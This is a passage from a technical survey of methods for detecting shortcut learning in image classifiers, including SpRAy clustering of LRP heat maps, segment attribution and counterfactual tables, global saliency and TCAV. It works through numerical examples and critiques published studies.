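Lapuschkin and colleagues call their clustering method Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It starts by computing an LRP map for every image of a class. It then lays a grid of 20 by 20 cells over each map and sums the relevance in each cell, so every image becomes a list of 400 numbers. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 cells gave qualitatively the same results.

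The next step is to build a graph in which each map is a point. SpRAy links two maps if either is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other, with $k = \log n$ for $n$ images. A class with 300 images would have a $k$ of about 6. Write $w_{ij} = 1$ if maps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if they don't, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links. The graph Laplacian is $L = D - W$. For any list $v$ of one number per map,

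$$v^T L\, v = \sum_{\text{links } (i,j)} (v_i - v_j)^2,$$

which is small when linked maps have similar numbers.

The eigenvalues of $L$ therefore reveal how many groups the graph contains. If the graph falls into separate pieces, one can give each piece its own number at no cost, and there is one eigenvalue of exactly zero per piece. Suppose three heat maps of tags all have links to each other, three maps of horses with riders do too, and no link joins the two groups. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. With one link between a tag map and a rider map, they become

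$$0,\quad 0.44,\quad 3,\quad 3,\quad 3,\quad 4.56.$$

Only one eigenvalue is now exactly zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3, called the eigengap, still indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.44 is proportional to $(1,\ 1,\ 0.56,\ -0.56,\ -1,\ -1)$. Its signs separate the two groups, and the entries for the two maps joined by the stray link are closest to zero.

Lapuschkin and colleagues use a normalised version of $L$, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes. An ordinary clustering algorithm then groups the maps by their entries in the eigenvectors. t-SNE can also plot the maps as points in two dimensions, with similar maps close together. Finally, a person looks at the pictures and heat maps in each SpRAy cluster and decides what they have in common, which is where the descriptions "tag" and "rider" come from.

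### Horses, aeroplanes and a sports car

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and again after the fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four clusters: a horse with its rider, the source tag in upright pictures, the source tag in wide pictures, and wooden hurdles with other show-jumping scenery. For the CNN's horse maps, the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single connected cloud. Clustering the photographs themselves gave the same result, so sorting the pictures by appearance would not have exposed the tag.

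Test scores would not have revealed it either. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision (a measure of how well it ranks pictures of a class above all others) of 80.5%, close to the CNN's 81.6%. Over all 20 classes, the CNN did much better, with 72.1% against 60.0%.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the finding by editing pictures. Removing the tag from a horse picture stopped the Fisher vector classifier from recognising the horse but hardly changed the CNN's output. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow made the Fisher vector classifier classify the picture as "horse". These edits are better evidence than the clusters, because they would show the classifier's dependence on the tag even if the LRP maps were wrong.

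It is harder to tell whether the CNN relied on hurdles. Both classifiers recognised horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles, but the CNN's heat maps highlighted the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees, not the hurdle. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the CNN was responding to the horse, which photographers at jumps tend to catch from the front and in full view. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the heat maps being right. Painting out the hurdles would test it directly.

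SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the CNN, which was using image padding to recognise aeroplanes. The CNN needs square input, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had scaled each picture to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the missing strips by repeating the border pixels. Aeroplane pictures often have a plain blue sky in the background, so their strips were mostly smooth and blue. One small cluster of aeroplane maps had strong relevance along the top and bottom edges, which the researchers had missed when they earlier inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye.

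They tested the suspicion by filling the strips in other ways. Every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score of aeroplane pictures. Random noise lowered it most, and a uniform sky blue lowered it less than random uniform colours did. In pictures without an aeroplane, sky-blue strips raised the "aeroplane" score. The effect was larger for the roughly 3,800 wide pictures, which get strips at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 upright ones, which get them at the sides. The heat maps had shown the same difference, with most of the strips' relevance at the top and bottom. The strips were only a supporting cue, since most of the CNN's relevance for aeroplanes still lay on the aeroplanes.

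### Larger datasets and typical examples

A person can compare the eigenvalues of 20 classes by eye, but not easily those of ImageNet's 1,000. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) automates this step by scoring each class on how cleanly its heat maps separate into clusters. The method clusters a class's maps several times, with different numbers of clusters, and each time compares the scatter between clusters with the scatter within them. The class's score is the average of these comparisons.

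Suppose four maps from one class lie on a line at 0, 1, 9 and 10, and the clusters are the first two and the last two. The cluster means are 0.5 and 9.5, and the overall mean is 5. The squared distances from the cluster means to the overall mean add up to 40.5, and the squared distances from the maps to their own cluster means add up to 1, so the ratio is 40.5. For a second class with maps at 0, 4, 6 and 10, split the same way, the ratio is 18/16, or about 1.1. The first class would go to the top of the list for inspection.

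A class can get a high score without anything being wrong, for example if the network recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails. SpRAy can also miss a shortcut that the network uses on every image of a class, because it detects strategies that differ between images. If every horse picture had the same tag in the same corner, the heat maps would all look alike and form a single cluster, so the class would get a low score despite the shortcut.

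*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) proposes Global Attribution Mapping, which summarises a collection of explanations by a few typical examples. The method treats each explanation as a weighted ranking of features. If the wheelhouse, sails and bow have an importance of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one picture and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in another, the two rankings agree. A picture with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 has the reverse order and is far from both. The method then groups the explanations around medoids, which are actual explanations chosen to be as close as possible to the rest of their group. The reader gets the medoid of each group and the share of the data that the group contains.

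SP-LIME, from *"Why Should I Trust You?"* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), picks a small number of images for a person to look at. LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's responses to altered copies of the input. SP-LIME scores each feature by the square root of its total absolute importance over all the explanations. If the totals are 25 for the wheelhouse, 16 for the sails and 9 for the bow, these features score 5, 4 and 3 points. An image whose explanation contains the wheelhouse and the sails scores 9, and one with the wheelhouse and the bow scores 8. The algorithm takes the first image, and the second then adds only the 3 points for the bow. This problem also has diminishing returns, but here the greedy choice is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible total for that number of images. The selection doesn't show how many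 other images rely on each feature, so a tag that matters in two pictures and one that matters in two hundred may each appear once.

Both methods need features that mean the same thing in every example, as the columns of a table do, but photographs don't provide them. LIME divides each photograph into its own patches, so the seventh patch of one doesn't correspond to the seventh patch of the next. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that images would need a quantity that can be compared across patches of different pictures, and left this to future work. Named parts, such as the hull and the sails, would be one solution.

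### One tag in four places

SpRAy compares heat maps cell by cell, but the same cell can hold different things in different pictures. If each map has a relevance of 1 in a single cell and 0 elsewhere, the distance between two maps is $\sqrt{2}$ whenever those cells differ, however far apart they are. A tag in the top left corner is therefore as far from a tag in the top right corner as it is from a horse in the centre. With enough pictures of each kind, a tag that appears in a different corner from picture to picture produces four clusters, and the distances don't indicate that they belong together.

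A mild form of this occurred with the horses, where the single source tag formed two clusters, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. One likely reason is the conversion to a square grid. A tag 100 pixels wide takes up 20% of the width of a 500-pixel-wide picture but 27% of a 375-pixel-wide one, so it covers different cells. Lapuschkin and colleagues count the two clusters as separate strategies, giving the classifier four in total, although three would be a better count.

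The opposite error is harder to notice. If some ships have a wheelhouse in the middle of the picture and others have sails there, their maps look alike on a coarse grid and end up in one cluster. The single cloud of CNN horse maps may mean that the CNN had one strategy for horses, or several whose cues all appeared near the centre. A coarser grid makes the method less sensitive to small shifts but also merges more cues that are close together.

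In PASCAL VOC, the source tag and the padding strips both have a fixed position in the frame, so clustering by position should find them. Its success with them is therefore weak evidence that it would find a cue that moves with the object.

One remedy is to stop the backward pass at a deeper layer, add up the relevance within each channel, and cluster the sums. If one channel responds to tags and another to horses, a picture that the classifier recognises by its tag gives $(1, 0)$ whichever corner the tag is in, and one that it recognises by the horse gives $(0, 1)$. The four tag clusters then become one. The summing is needed because each channel of a convolutional layer is still a grid, and adding up its values removes the position.

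Clustering channel totals has drawbacks. People can't inspect a list of 512 totals as they would a heat map, so they have to guess from the images what a cluster has in common. The method also works only if the channels separate the cues, and a channel that responds to both tags and fences would merge them. Totals also discard position, which is sometimes informative. A channel for smooth blue areas might respond equally to real sky and to the padding strips, and the totals would then hide the aeroplane shortcut that the pixel maps revealed. It therefore makes sense to cluster both ways and compare the results. Other methods extend the idea by clustering concept scores instead of pixels or raw channels.

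### A test with known groups

PASCAL VOC has no list of the images that its classifiers recognise by a shortcut, so nobody can count how many SpRAy missed. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared methods for correcting networks that rely on shortcuts, using data that allows such a count. Most of these methods require knowing which images contain the shortcut, so Delzer and Bender tried to identify these images with SpRAy.

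They trained ResNet-18 networks on five two-class problems, each with one known shortcut:

| Dataset | What defines the class | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | brightness of a small square | brightness of the background |
| Smiling | smiling or not | how opaque a watermark is |
| Blond | blond hair or not | gender |
| Camelyon17 | healthy or cancerous tissue | colour cast of the hospital's images |
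| Follicles | maturity of an ovarian follicle | its size |

Each dataset had 1,000 images and came in two versions, except for Follicles, which was used unchanged. In the symmetric version, the shortcut agreed with the class in 98% of the images, so each class of 500 had a minority group of 10 images that broke the pattern, 8 for training and 2 for validation. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut was evenly split in one class, and only the other class had a minority group of 10. The networks learned the shortcuts. On new images from the group each network handled worst, accuracy was 1.8% for symmetric Squares and 7.3% for symmetric Smiling.

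The next table shows how well SpRAy recovered the minority groups. The share correct is the percentage of the images SpRAy assigned to a group that actually belonged to it. The last column is calculated from this share and the group sizes.

| Minority group | Images SpRAy put in it | Share correct | True members found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric, dark square | 10 | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| Squares, symmetric, bright square | 11 | 81.8% | 9 of 10 |
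| Squares, asymmetric | 9 | 100% | 9 of 10 |
| Smiling, symmetric, not smiling | 30 | 20.0% | 6 of 10 |
| Smiling, symmetric, smiling | 12 | 58.3% | 7 of 10 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, cancerous | 11 | 72.7% | 8 of 10 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 11 | 81.8% | 9 of 10 |
| Follicles, immature but large | 92 | 76.1% | 70 of 125 |
| Follicles, growing but small | 145 | 63.4% | 92 of 114 |

Delzer and Bender obtained no usable groups for asymmetric Smiling, for either version of Blond, or for the healthy tissue in symmetric Camelyon17.

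Images chosen at random from a class of 500 would be right 2% of the time, so even the 20% for faces that aren't smiling is well above chance. But anyone using that group to correct the network would be working with 24 wrong images out of 30. The majority groups in the symmetric datasets were at least 99% correct, which means little, since putting every image in the majority group would give 98%.

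The figures also make the method look better than it is, because people drew the groups. Delzer and Bender tried four standard clustering algorithms on the eigenvectors, but these almost never gave usable results. They suspect this was because the groups differed extremely in size. The groups in the table are clusters they outlined by hand on plots from t-SNE and a similar method, UMAP, after trying many settings. They knew what shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same groups.

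The choice of layer mattered more than any other setting, and deeper layers were not always better. For Squares, relevance at an intermediate layer separated bright from dark backgrounds more clearly than relevance at the penultimate layer. For most of the other datasets, one of the last two layers before the output worked best. This supports using deeper layers in general, but a researcher who doesn't know the shortcut has no obvious way to tell which layer's clusters to trust. Some heat maps that were easy to read led to poor clusters, and some poor heat maps for Squares led to excellent ones, so researchers can't choose a layer by how good its heat maps look.

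The failures are partly due to the small size of the groups. In a graph that links each map to its 20 nearest neighbours, a group of 10 can't form a separate piece. Each map has only nine others in its group, so at least 11 of its links must lead outside it. But size doesn't explain the poor result on asymmetric Camelyon17, where the healthy tissue was evenly divided between the two hospitals. SpRAy's two groups there were only 71.3% and 64.5% correct, and guessing would give about 50%. The corresponding figures for Squares, in the same arrangement, were 99.2% and 98.4%.

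The kind of shortcut also matters. The horse tag is either present or absent, but every face in Smiling has a watermark in the same corner, and only its opacity varies. If a map marks the watermark, the position of the mark can't distinguish the groups, so any difference must be in the strength or sign of the relevance. Gender, the shortcut in Blond, has no single location.

Some of the clusters that the table counts as errors may reveal shortcuts other than the one the researchers had in mind. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped together a few images that had a black bar across part of the picture, and the bar happened to occur only in healthy tissue. In Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender think these features may have gone with the class by chance in such small samples, in which case the network could have been using them too. Editing out the bar, as Lapuschkin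 and colleagues did with the tag, would show whether the network relied on it.

Correction can work less well when SpRAy groups the images poorly. One of the correction methods trains the network to be less sensitive to the direction in feature space that represents the shortcut. On symmetric Smiling, it raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 51.3% to 68.7% with the true labels, but only to 57.0% with SpRAy's. On symmetric Squares, it did better with SpRAy's labels (86.8%) than with the true ones (79.6%), although the two sets of labels were nearly identical. With two validation images per minority group, differences of this size may be due to chance.

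### Images that line up

Averaging and clustering by position should work better on aligned scans. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, used 990 brain scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They warped every scan to fit a standard brain template, so each position shows roughly the same anatomy in everyone.

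They then trained small three-dimensional CNNs on eight versions of the scans. Some versions showed the whole head, and others only the brain, after software had removed the skull and everything else around it. Some kept the grey values, and others were reduced to black and white at one of three thresholds, which preserves shapes but removes most of the texture. Mean accuracies for four of the eight were:

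| Input | Grey values | Black and white, highest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 71.1% | 78.0% |
| Brain only | 81.6% | 81.6% |

The standard deviations between training runs were four to five percentage points, so on brain-only scans the networks did about as well without texture as with it. The average LRP maps help explain this, because relevance on these scans was concentrated along the outline of the brain, which removing the skull had turned into a sharp edge.

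Tinauer and colleagues interpret the reliance on the outline as a shortcut that the preprocessing created. The accuracies alone don't establish this. A network trained on black-and-white scans has to use shapes, so its success shows that shapes are sufficient, but a network trained on grey values might still use texture. The heat maps provide some of the missing evidence. The maps for grey brain-only scans had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.58 with those for black-and-white brain-only scans, but only 0.13 with those for grey whole-head scans. The higher correlations are still moderate, so the networks may differ in what they use.

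The brain's outline could be hot in the average map for at least two reasons. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so its shape can carry real signs of the disease. The software that removes the skull might also cut slightly differently around a shrunken brain, leaving an artefact. Both would make the same edge hot, so the map alone can't distinguish them. Comparing several skull-removal programs, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues compared ways of padding, could help to separate the two.

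Alignment also removes the main objection to clustering by position, which is that differences in position between photographs may only reflect where the photographer pointed the camera. If two groups of aligned scans have relevance in different places, the network is probably using different anatomy. Small misalignments still matter when the relevance lies along a thin line, because two outlines one voxel wide and one voxel apart don't overlap. Shrinking the maps before clustering, as SpRAy does, would reduce this problem.

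The clusters might also represent individual people instead of strategies. The patients had about six scans each and the healthy participants about five, and two scans of the same brain are likely to produce similar heat maps. With a $k$ of about 6, most of a scan's nearest neighbours could be other scans of the same person. Tinauer and colleagues kept all of a person's scans in the same part of the data, which keeps repeated scans from inflating the accuracy figures but doesn't prevent them from clustering together. Using one scan per person for the clustering would prevent this.

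## Adding up saliency over named parts of the image

SpRAy compares heat maps by position, which suits aligned scans better than photographs. An alternative is to locate parts such as the eyes, the mane or a watermark in each photograph, then add up the saliency inside each part. Saliency on a watermark is then counted under the same label whichever corner the watermark is in.

Adding up saliency over named parts requires a segmentation model, which takes an image and returns masks. A mask is a grid of ones and zeros that marks the pixels of one object or part. Some segmentation models can only use names from a fixed list, while others accept names from the user. *SAM 3* (2025), from Meta, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask for every matching object. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) instead matches each image to a similar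 one with annotated parts and copies the part names across.

### One part at a time

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, studied networks that diagnose skin lesions from photographs. Many of the photographs show ink, which doctors use to mark the site of a biopsy. If $A$ is the set of inked pixels in an image and $g_p$ the saliency of pixel $p$, the image's score is the mean

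$$m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p \in A} g_p,$$

and the average of $m$ over many images is the global saliency of ink.

Hinns and Martens point out that a global saliency of 15 means little on its own, because it depends on the saliency method, the dataset and the network. If pixel scores have a standard deviation of 5 in two networks' maps, but average 10 in one and 20 in the other, then a score of 15 for ink is one standard deviation above average in the first and one below in the second. Pfau and colleagues normalised their scores in this way, separately for each network, after finding that two networks with statistically indistinguishable confidence could still have clearly different distributions of saliency.

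They then compared networks trained on different data. Their original collection had 12,563 images in seven classes, and the share with ink ranged from 48% for moles to 76% for actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage. A balanced version had ink in 66% of every class, so the presence of ink did not help predict the diagnosis. Ink saliency varied less between classes for the network trained on the balanced version (variance 0.003, against 0.007), but the difference was not statistically significant.

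Pfau and colleagues got clearer evidence by replacing everything except the ink with a flat colour, which removed the lesion. The network trained on the original collection still gave the same diagnosis for 52% of the images. The one trained on the balanced version changed its output to "other" for 79%, which is sensible when there is no lesion.

The scores also did not show why ink mattered. Melanoma had the highest ink saliency in the original network, although only 58% of melanoma pictures contained ink, a smaller share than in most other classes. Pfau and colleagues suggest that ink looks like dark pigment, but they did not test this.

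### Segment Attribution Tables

Hinns and Martens extend the idea to many parts at once. Their Segment Attribution Table has one row for each named part of an image. If $M_i$ is the set of pixels in the mask of part $i$, the row contains Pfau and colleagues' mean, taken over those pixels:

$$m_i = \frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{p \in M_i} g_p.$$

If the saliency method produces negative values, the table uses the absolute value $|m_i|$.

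Suppose every pixel of a ship's hull has a relevance of 3, every pixel of a cloud has −3, and half the pixels of the sails have 5 and the other half −5. The means are 3, −3 and 0, and their absolute values are 3, 3 and 0. Hinns and Martens deliberately take the absolute value after averaging, so that a part with mixed signals ranks below one whose pixels agree. But this gives the hull and the cloud the same score, although the cloud counted against "ship". A reader could easily mistake the cloud for a shortcut. Printing the sign next to the score would prevent this.

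The mean also favours small parts. A watermark of 100 pixels with a mean of 0.0135 has a total saliency of 1.35, while a mane of 1,000 pixels with a mean of 0.0051 has a total of 5.1. The tables also record the total and the size of each mask, but the published comparisons use the mean.

Within each image, the part with the highest score gets rank 1. Ranks can be compared across images even if one map's values are twice as large as another's, but they don't show how far apart the scores are.

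To summarise a class, Hinns and Martens combine the tables of many images, and they have to decide what to do when a part is missing from some of them. Relative aggregation averages a part's scores over the images where the segmentation model found it. Absolute aggregation averages over all images and counts a missing part as zero. Suppose a watermark scores 0.0135 in one of five images and is absent from the other four, while a mane scores 0.0051 in all five:

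| Aggregation | Watermark | Mane | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | 0.0135 | 0.0051 | watermark |
| Absolute | 0.0027 | 0.0051 | mane |

Both results are correct. Relative aggregation measures how much the watermark matters in the images that contain it, which is useful for finding a rare shortcut, while absolute aggregation measures how much it matters to the class as a whole.

When parts are ranked, those missing from an image need a rank too. Hinns and Martens state that each missing part gets a rank one more than the number of parts in the image, so if the model finds six of twelve parts, each missing part gets rank 7. Their diagrams seem to give missing parts a worse rank than this. The average ranks printed for the twelve parts of a Chihuahua add up to 78, which is 1 + 2 + … + 12. This total is consistent with the missing parts sharing the remaining places, which would give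 each missing part a rank of 9.5 when six of twelve are found.

The choice of aggregation can reverse the result on real data too. The segmentation model found hooves in 32 of 100 zebra photographs. Hooves were the most important part of a zebra by relative rank, but ninth of twelve by absolute rank. Relative ranks can be unreliable for parts that are rarely detected. The model found claws in only one Chihuahua photograph, where they ranked third, which puts them ahead of ears, which averaged 3.56 over 98 photographs. A part can also rank well because the model found few others in the photograph, as in a close-up with three parts, where the least important still ranks third.

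### What the tables showed

Hinns and Martens ranked the parts of fire engines and zebras in the same way as those of the Chihuahuas, with VGG-16 and 100 photographs per class. They asked ChatGPT for twelve characteristic parts of each class, edited the lists, and gave the names to a segmentation model called DINO-X. By absolute rank, the Chihuahua's eyes came first, followed by the nose and ears, and the fire engine's wheels were ahead of its windows and cabin. (The paper prints the same Chihuahua diagram under the names of two different saliency methods, so one label must be wrong, but the top three are the same in all the candidates.)

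The zebra's stripes ranked only eighth, although the segmentation model found them more often than any other part. The table doesn't show whether the network recognises zebras mainly by their heads or whether only the edges of the stripes are salient, in which case averaging over the whole striped area would also give the stripes a low score.

The next experiment used a dataset of six actions in which the training pictures share a typical background. The climbers, for example, are all on rock walls. Hinns and Martens compared a CNN trained on these pictures with a less biased one, whose training data also included some pictures with other backgrounds. These are the average ranks, where a lower number means more important:

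| Class | Person, biased → less biased | Background part, biased → less biased |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 2.25 → 1.91 | rock, 2.21 → 3.03 |
| Diving | 4.21 → 3.88 | water, 2.51 → 3.49 |
| Fishing | 4.32 → 3.87 | sea, 3.34 → 3.76 |

The person became more important in all three classes and these backgrounds became less important, as one would hope. But the person's gains are small, and one part's rank can change just because another's does. In the biased climbing network, rock and person ranked almost equally. If rock fell from just above the person to just below in a third of the pictures, the person's average rank would improve by about 0.33 even if the person's own saliency stayed the same. The person came first in only one of the six rankings, the one for the less biased climbing network.

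In the most informative experiment, Hinns and Martens trained CNNs to tell horses from zebras and added a known shortcut, a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra training pictures. They varied the share of marked pictures across networks, then explained each network's predictions on zebra pictures that all had a watermark.

| Marked zebra pictures in training | Average rank of the watermark | Place among 12 parts |
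|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.50 | 11th |
| 10% | 9.74 | 12th |
| 15% | 4.98 | 2nd |
| 20% | 3.88 | 1st |
| 25% | 2.27 | 1st |
| 50% | 1.92 | 1st |

The 0% row provides a baseline for the other scores, because that network was trained without watermarks. The watermark stands out from about 15%. Accuracy stayed fairly stable up to 25%, where the results with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 percentage points. At 100% the difference was 50 points, and the network had learned only the watermark.

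So the tables can reveal a shortcut before it lowers accuracy much. But accuracy changes only when an answer changes. Comparing the "zebra" score before and after adding a watermark to a test picture might reveal the reliance just as early, without a saliency map. Hinns and Martens also seem to have trained only one network per share, so the sharp change between 10% and 15% could partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

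The test conditions were favourable too. The researchers had added "watermark" to the list of parts themselves, and every picture they explained had one. Suppose that in an ordinary collection only 15% of the zebra pictures had a watermark, and that the part ranked 4.98 where present and about 9.7 where missing. Its absolute rank would be about 9.0, which few readers would notice, although relative aggregation would still give 4.98.

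### Editing the parts instead

Hinns and Martens (2024) had earlier used named parts without saliency maps in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*. They edited one part at a time, ran the classifier again, and counted how often the predicted class changed. The edit can be a blur, a change of colour, or inpainting, in which a generative model fills the area with new content.

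Editing an image can show which property of a part affects the prediction. In one experiment, each of the ten handwritten digits had its own background colour. Changing the background to the next digit's background colour changed every prediction. A saliency map could have marked the background but would not have shown that its colour was the reason.

On the action dataset, a CNN correctly classified 99.43% of the training pictures and 21.41% of the test pictures, which have different backgrounds. When Hinns and Martens blurred parts of the training pictures, rock accounted for 46.2% of the changed predictions in the climbing class, followed by trees with 11.7%. They could therefore identify rock as the likely shortcut without the test pictures.

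These percentages depend on the denominator, much as Segment Attribution Tables depend on the aggregation. In another horse and zebra experiment, 10% of the horse training pictures had a watermark, which is about 5% of all the pictures. Two of the rows were:

| Part | Changed predictions, share of all images | Changed predictions, share of images where found |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 5.3% | 16.3% |
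| Watermark | 1.2% | 24.5% |

The watermark ranks behind six other parts when counted over all images, but first when counted over the images where the segmentation model found it, only just ahead of banners (23.8%) and rock (21.7%). The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers inpainted the watermarks but blurred the other parts. Running the same edits on a network trained without watermarks would show how many of the changes came from the inpainting alone.

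Hinns and Martens argue that such explanations are always faithful, since the prediction does change. The edited picture does get a different prediction, but changing the named part may not be the cause. When they replaced the water around rowing boats with grass, a ResNet-50 changed its prediction about 70% of the time. In at least one picture, the generative model had also altered the faces of the people on board and added text. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* addresses this problem with an editing method that confines most of the change to the area of the shortcut.

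Counting changed predictions can also miss parts that matter. If either a wheelhouse or sails is enough for the classifier to predict "ship", removing only one of them from a ship that has both leaves the prediction unchanged, so neither part is counted. To find such parts, the researcher would also have to remove parts in pairs, and twelve parts make 66 pairs per image.

### Limits of a list of parts

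Neither kind of table can show a shortcut that is missing from the list of parts. The segmentation model that Hinns and Martens used for the action dataset has 133 possible labels, and "watermark" isn't one of them. If the list has only twelve body parts, the table for a network that recognises horses by a tag would still rank manes, eyes and ears.

In their 2024 experiments, Hinns and Martens partly addressed this gap by labelling all leftover pixels "unrecognised". This category accounted for 5.4% of the changed predictions in the climbing class. The later tables have no row for it, although one would be easy to add. With LRP, the relevance of all pixels sums to the class score, so an "unrecognised" row would show how much of the score lies outside every named part.

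*H-Sets* (2026) addresses a related concern, that a segmentation model might hide a meaningless cue by limiting explanations to meaningful objects. Its test used a digit classifier trained on images with a decoy patch that correlated with the class, and the resulting maps highlighted the patch. This suggests that segmentation without a list of names can reveal such cues, but a table of named parts would still omit a patch that nobody thought to name.

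In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) replace named parts with regions that are the same in every image, such as grid cells or the regions of an anatomical atlas, and rank them by average saliency. They then compare the rankings of three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict an attribute such as sex. If the tested network's ranking is closer to the sex classifier's than the balanced network's ranking is, the tested network may be using sex as a shortcut. The method also provides a comparison for every score. But the researcher has to suspect the attribute in advance and have labels for it, and because the regions are fixed, the results again depend on where things appear in the image.

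Segmentation errors directly affect the result. Suppose 10 of 1,000 horse pictures have a watermark with a saliency of 0.0135. The segmentation model finds nine of them but also labels 20 pieces of fence, with a saliency of 0.001, as watermarks. The watermark's relative average falls to 0.0049, just below the mane's 0.0051, so the shortcut no longer ranks first. Such errors are realistic. Hinns and Martens report that the segmentation model that accepted any name made more mistakes than the one with a fixed list, which itself often labelled zebras as horses. Pfau and colleagues judged their ink masks to be as good as a person's in 95% of images, but they had no hand-drawn masks to compare them with.

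Even a perfect mask doesn't help if the saliency map is too coarse for it. In *FaceX*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) averaged Grad-CAM maps over 19 regions of the face for networks with planted shortcuts. The shortcut's region usually ranked near the top, but eyeglasses ranked only sixth in a gender classifier, where the top regions were the eyes, eyebrows and nose. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that the network had seen too few faces with glasses. Another possible reason is that a Grad-CAM cell covers both the glasses and the face around them, so the map can't separate their saliency.

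Adding up saliency over parts preserves any error that all the maps share. For example, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists zero gradients for important features among the failures of saliency methods. If this happens to the sails in every photograph, they will rank at the bottom of the table however many photographs the researcher adds. Editing the parts can check for this because it doesn't depend on gradients. The check has to include some low-ranked parts, because editing only the top-ranked ones would take less work but would never test the sails.

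## Describing a class by concepts and prototypes

Even a perfect table of parts doesn't show what the network recognised in each part. If the sails rank first for "ship", the network may have responded to their triangular shape, their white colour or the texture of the canvas, and all three occupy the same pixels. A saliency map has the same limit, because it shows where the evidence is but not what it is. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a ResNet50 that classified a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. A heat map of the picture doesn't explain the mistake. The CRAFT method traced it mainly to two concepts: dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski trousers, which people often wear when they clear snow.

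A concept here is a direction, a channel or a group of image patches in the network's features that researchers treat as one meaningful property. A person with a hypothesis may propose it, or an algorithm may find it by searching the features for recurring patterns.

### Testing a concept that a person proposes

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is a way to check, for example, whether stripes raise a network's "zebra" score. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) defines a concept by examples. A researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, records the network's activations for both at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector $v$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary that points towards the striped side.

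Write $f(x)$ for the activations of image $x$ at that layer and $h_k$ for the rest of the network, which turns them into the score of class $k$. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v,$$

which is positive if a small step towards "striped" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ with a positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

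Suppose the layer has two channels, the vector for stripes is $v = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, and there are five photographs of zebras:

| Photograph | Gradient of the "zebra" score | Sensitivity to stripes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| 5 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |

Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so it would still be 0.8 if the fourth were −50 and the others were 0.01. It also misses concepts whose effect has levelled off. If a zebra has so many stripes that more would not raise the class score, its sensitivity is zero, and the photograph counts against the concept.

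Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and reject a concept unless its average score differs significantly from 0.5. This test rejected a high score for "dotted" in zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet. A concept can pass the test without being important, because if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is already highly significant.

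The meaning of the TCAV score also depends on the layer. If only global average pooling and a single linear layer follow it, the gradient of the "zebra" score is the same for every image. All zebras then have the same sensitivity, so each training run gives a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1. An average of 0.8 would mean that the stripes vector raised the "zebra" score in 80% of the training runs, and would not show how zebras differ.

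Using TCAV, Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and arms for dumbbells. The dumbbell test used only 30 pictures per concept, collected with an image search engine. They also studied a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. Its grade 1 predictions were sensitive to a kind of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. The network often graded grade 1 cases too severely, and this sensitivity is a plausible cause.

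### Collecting concepts from image segments

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thinks of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which looks for candidate concepts in the images themselves.

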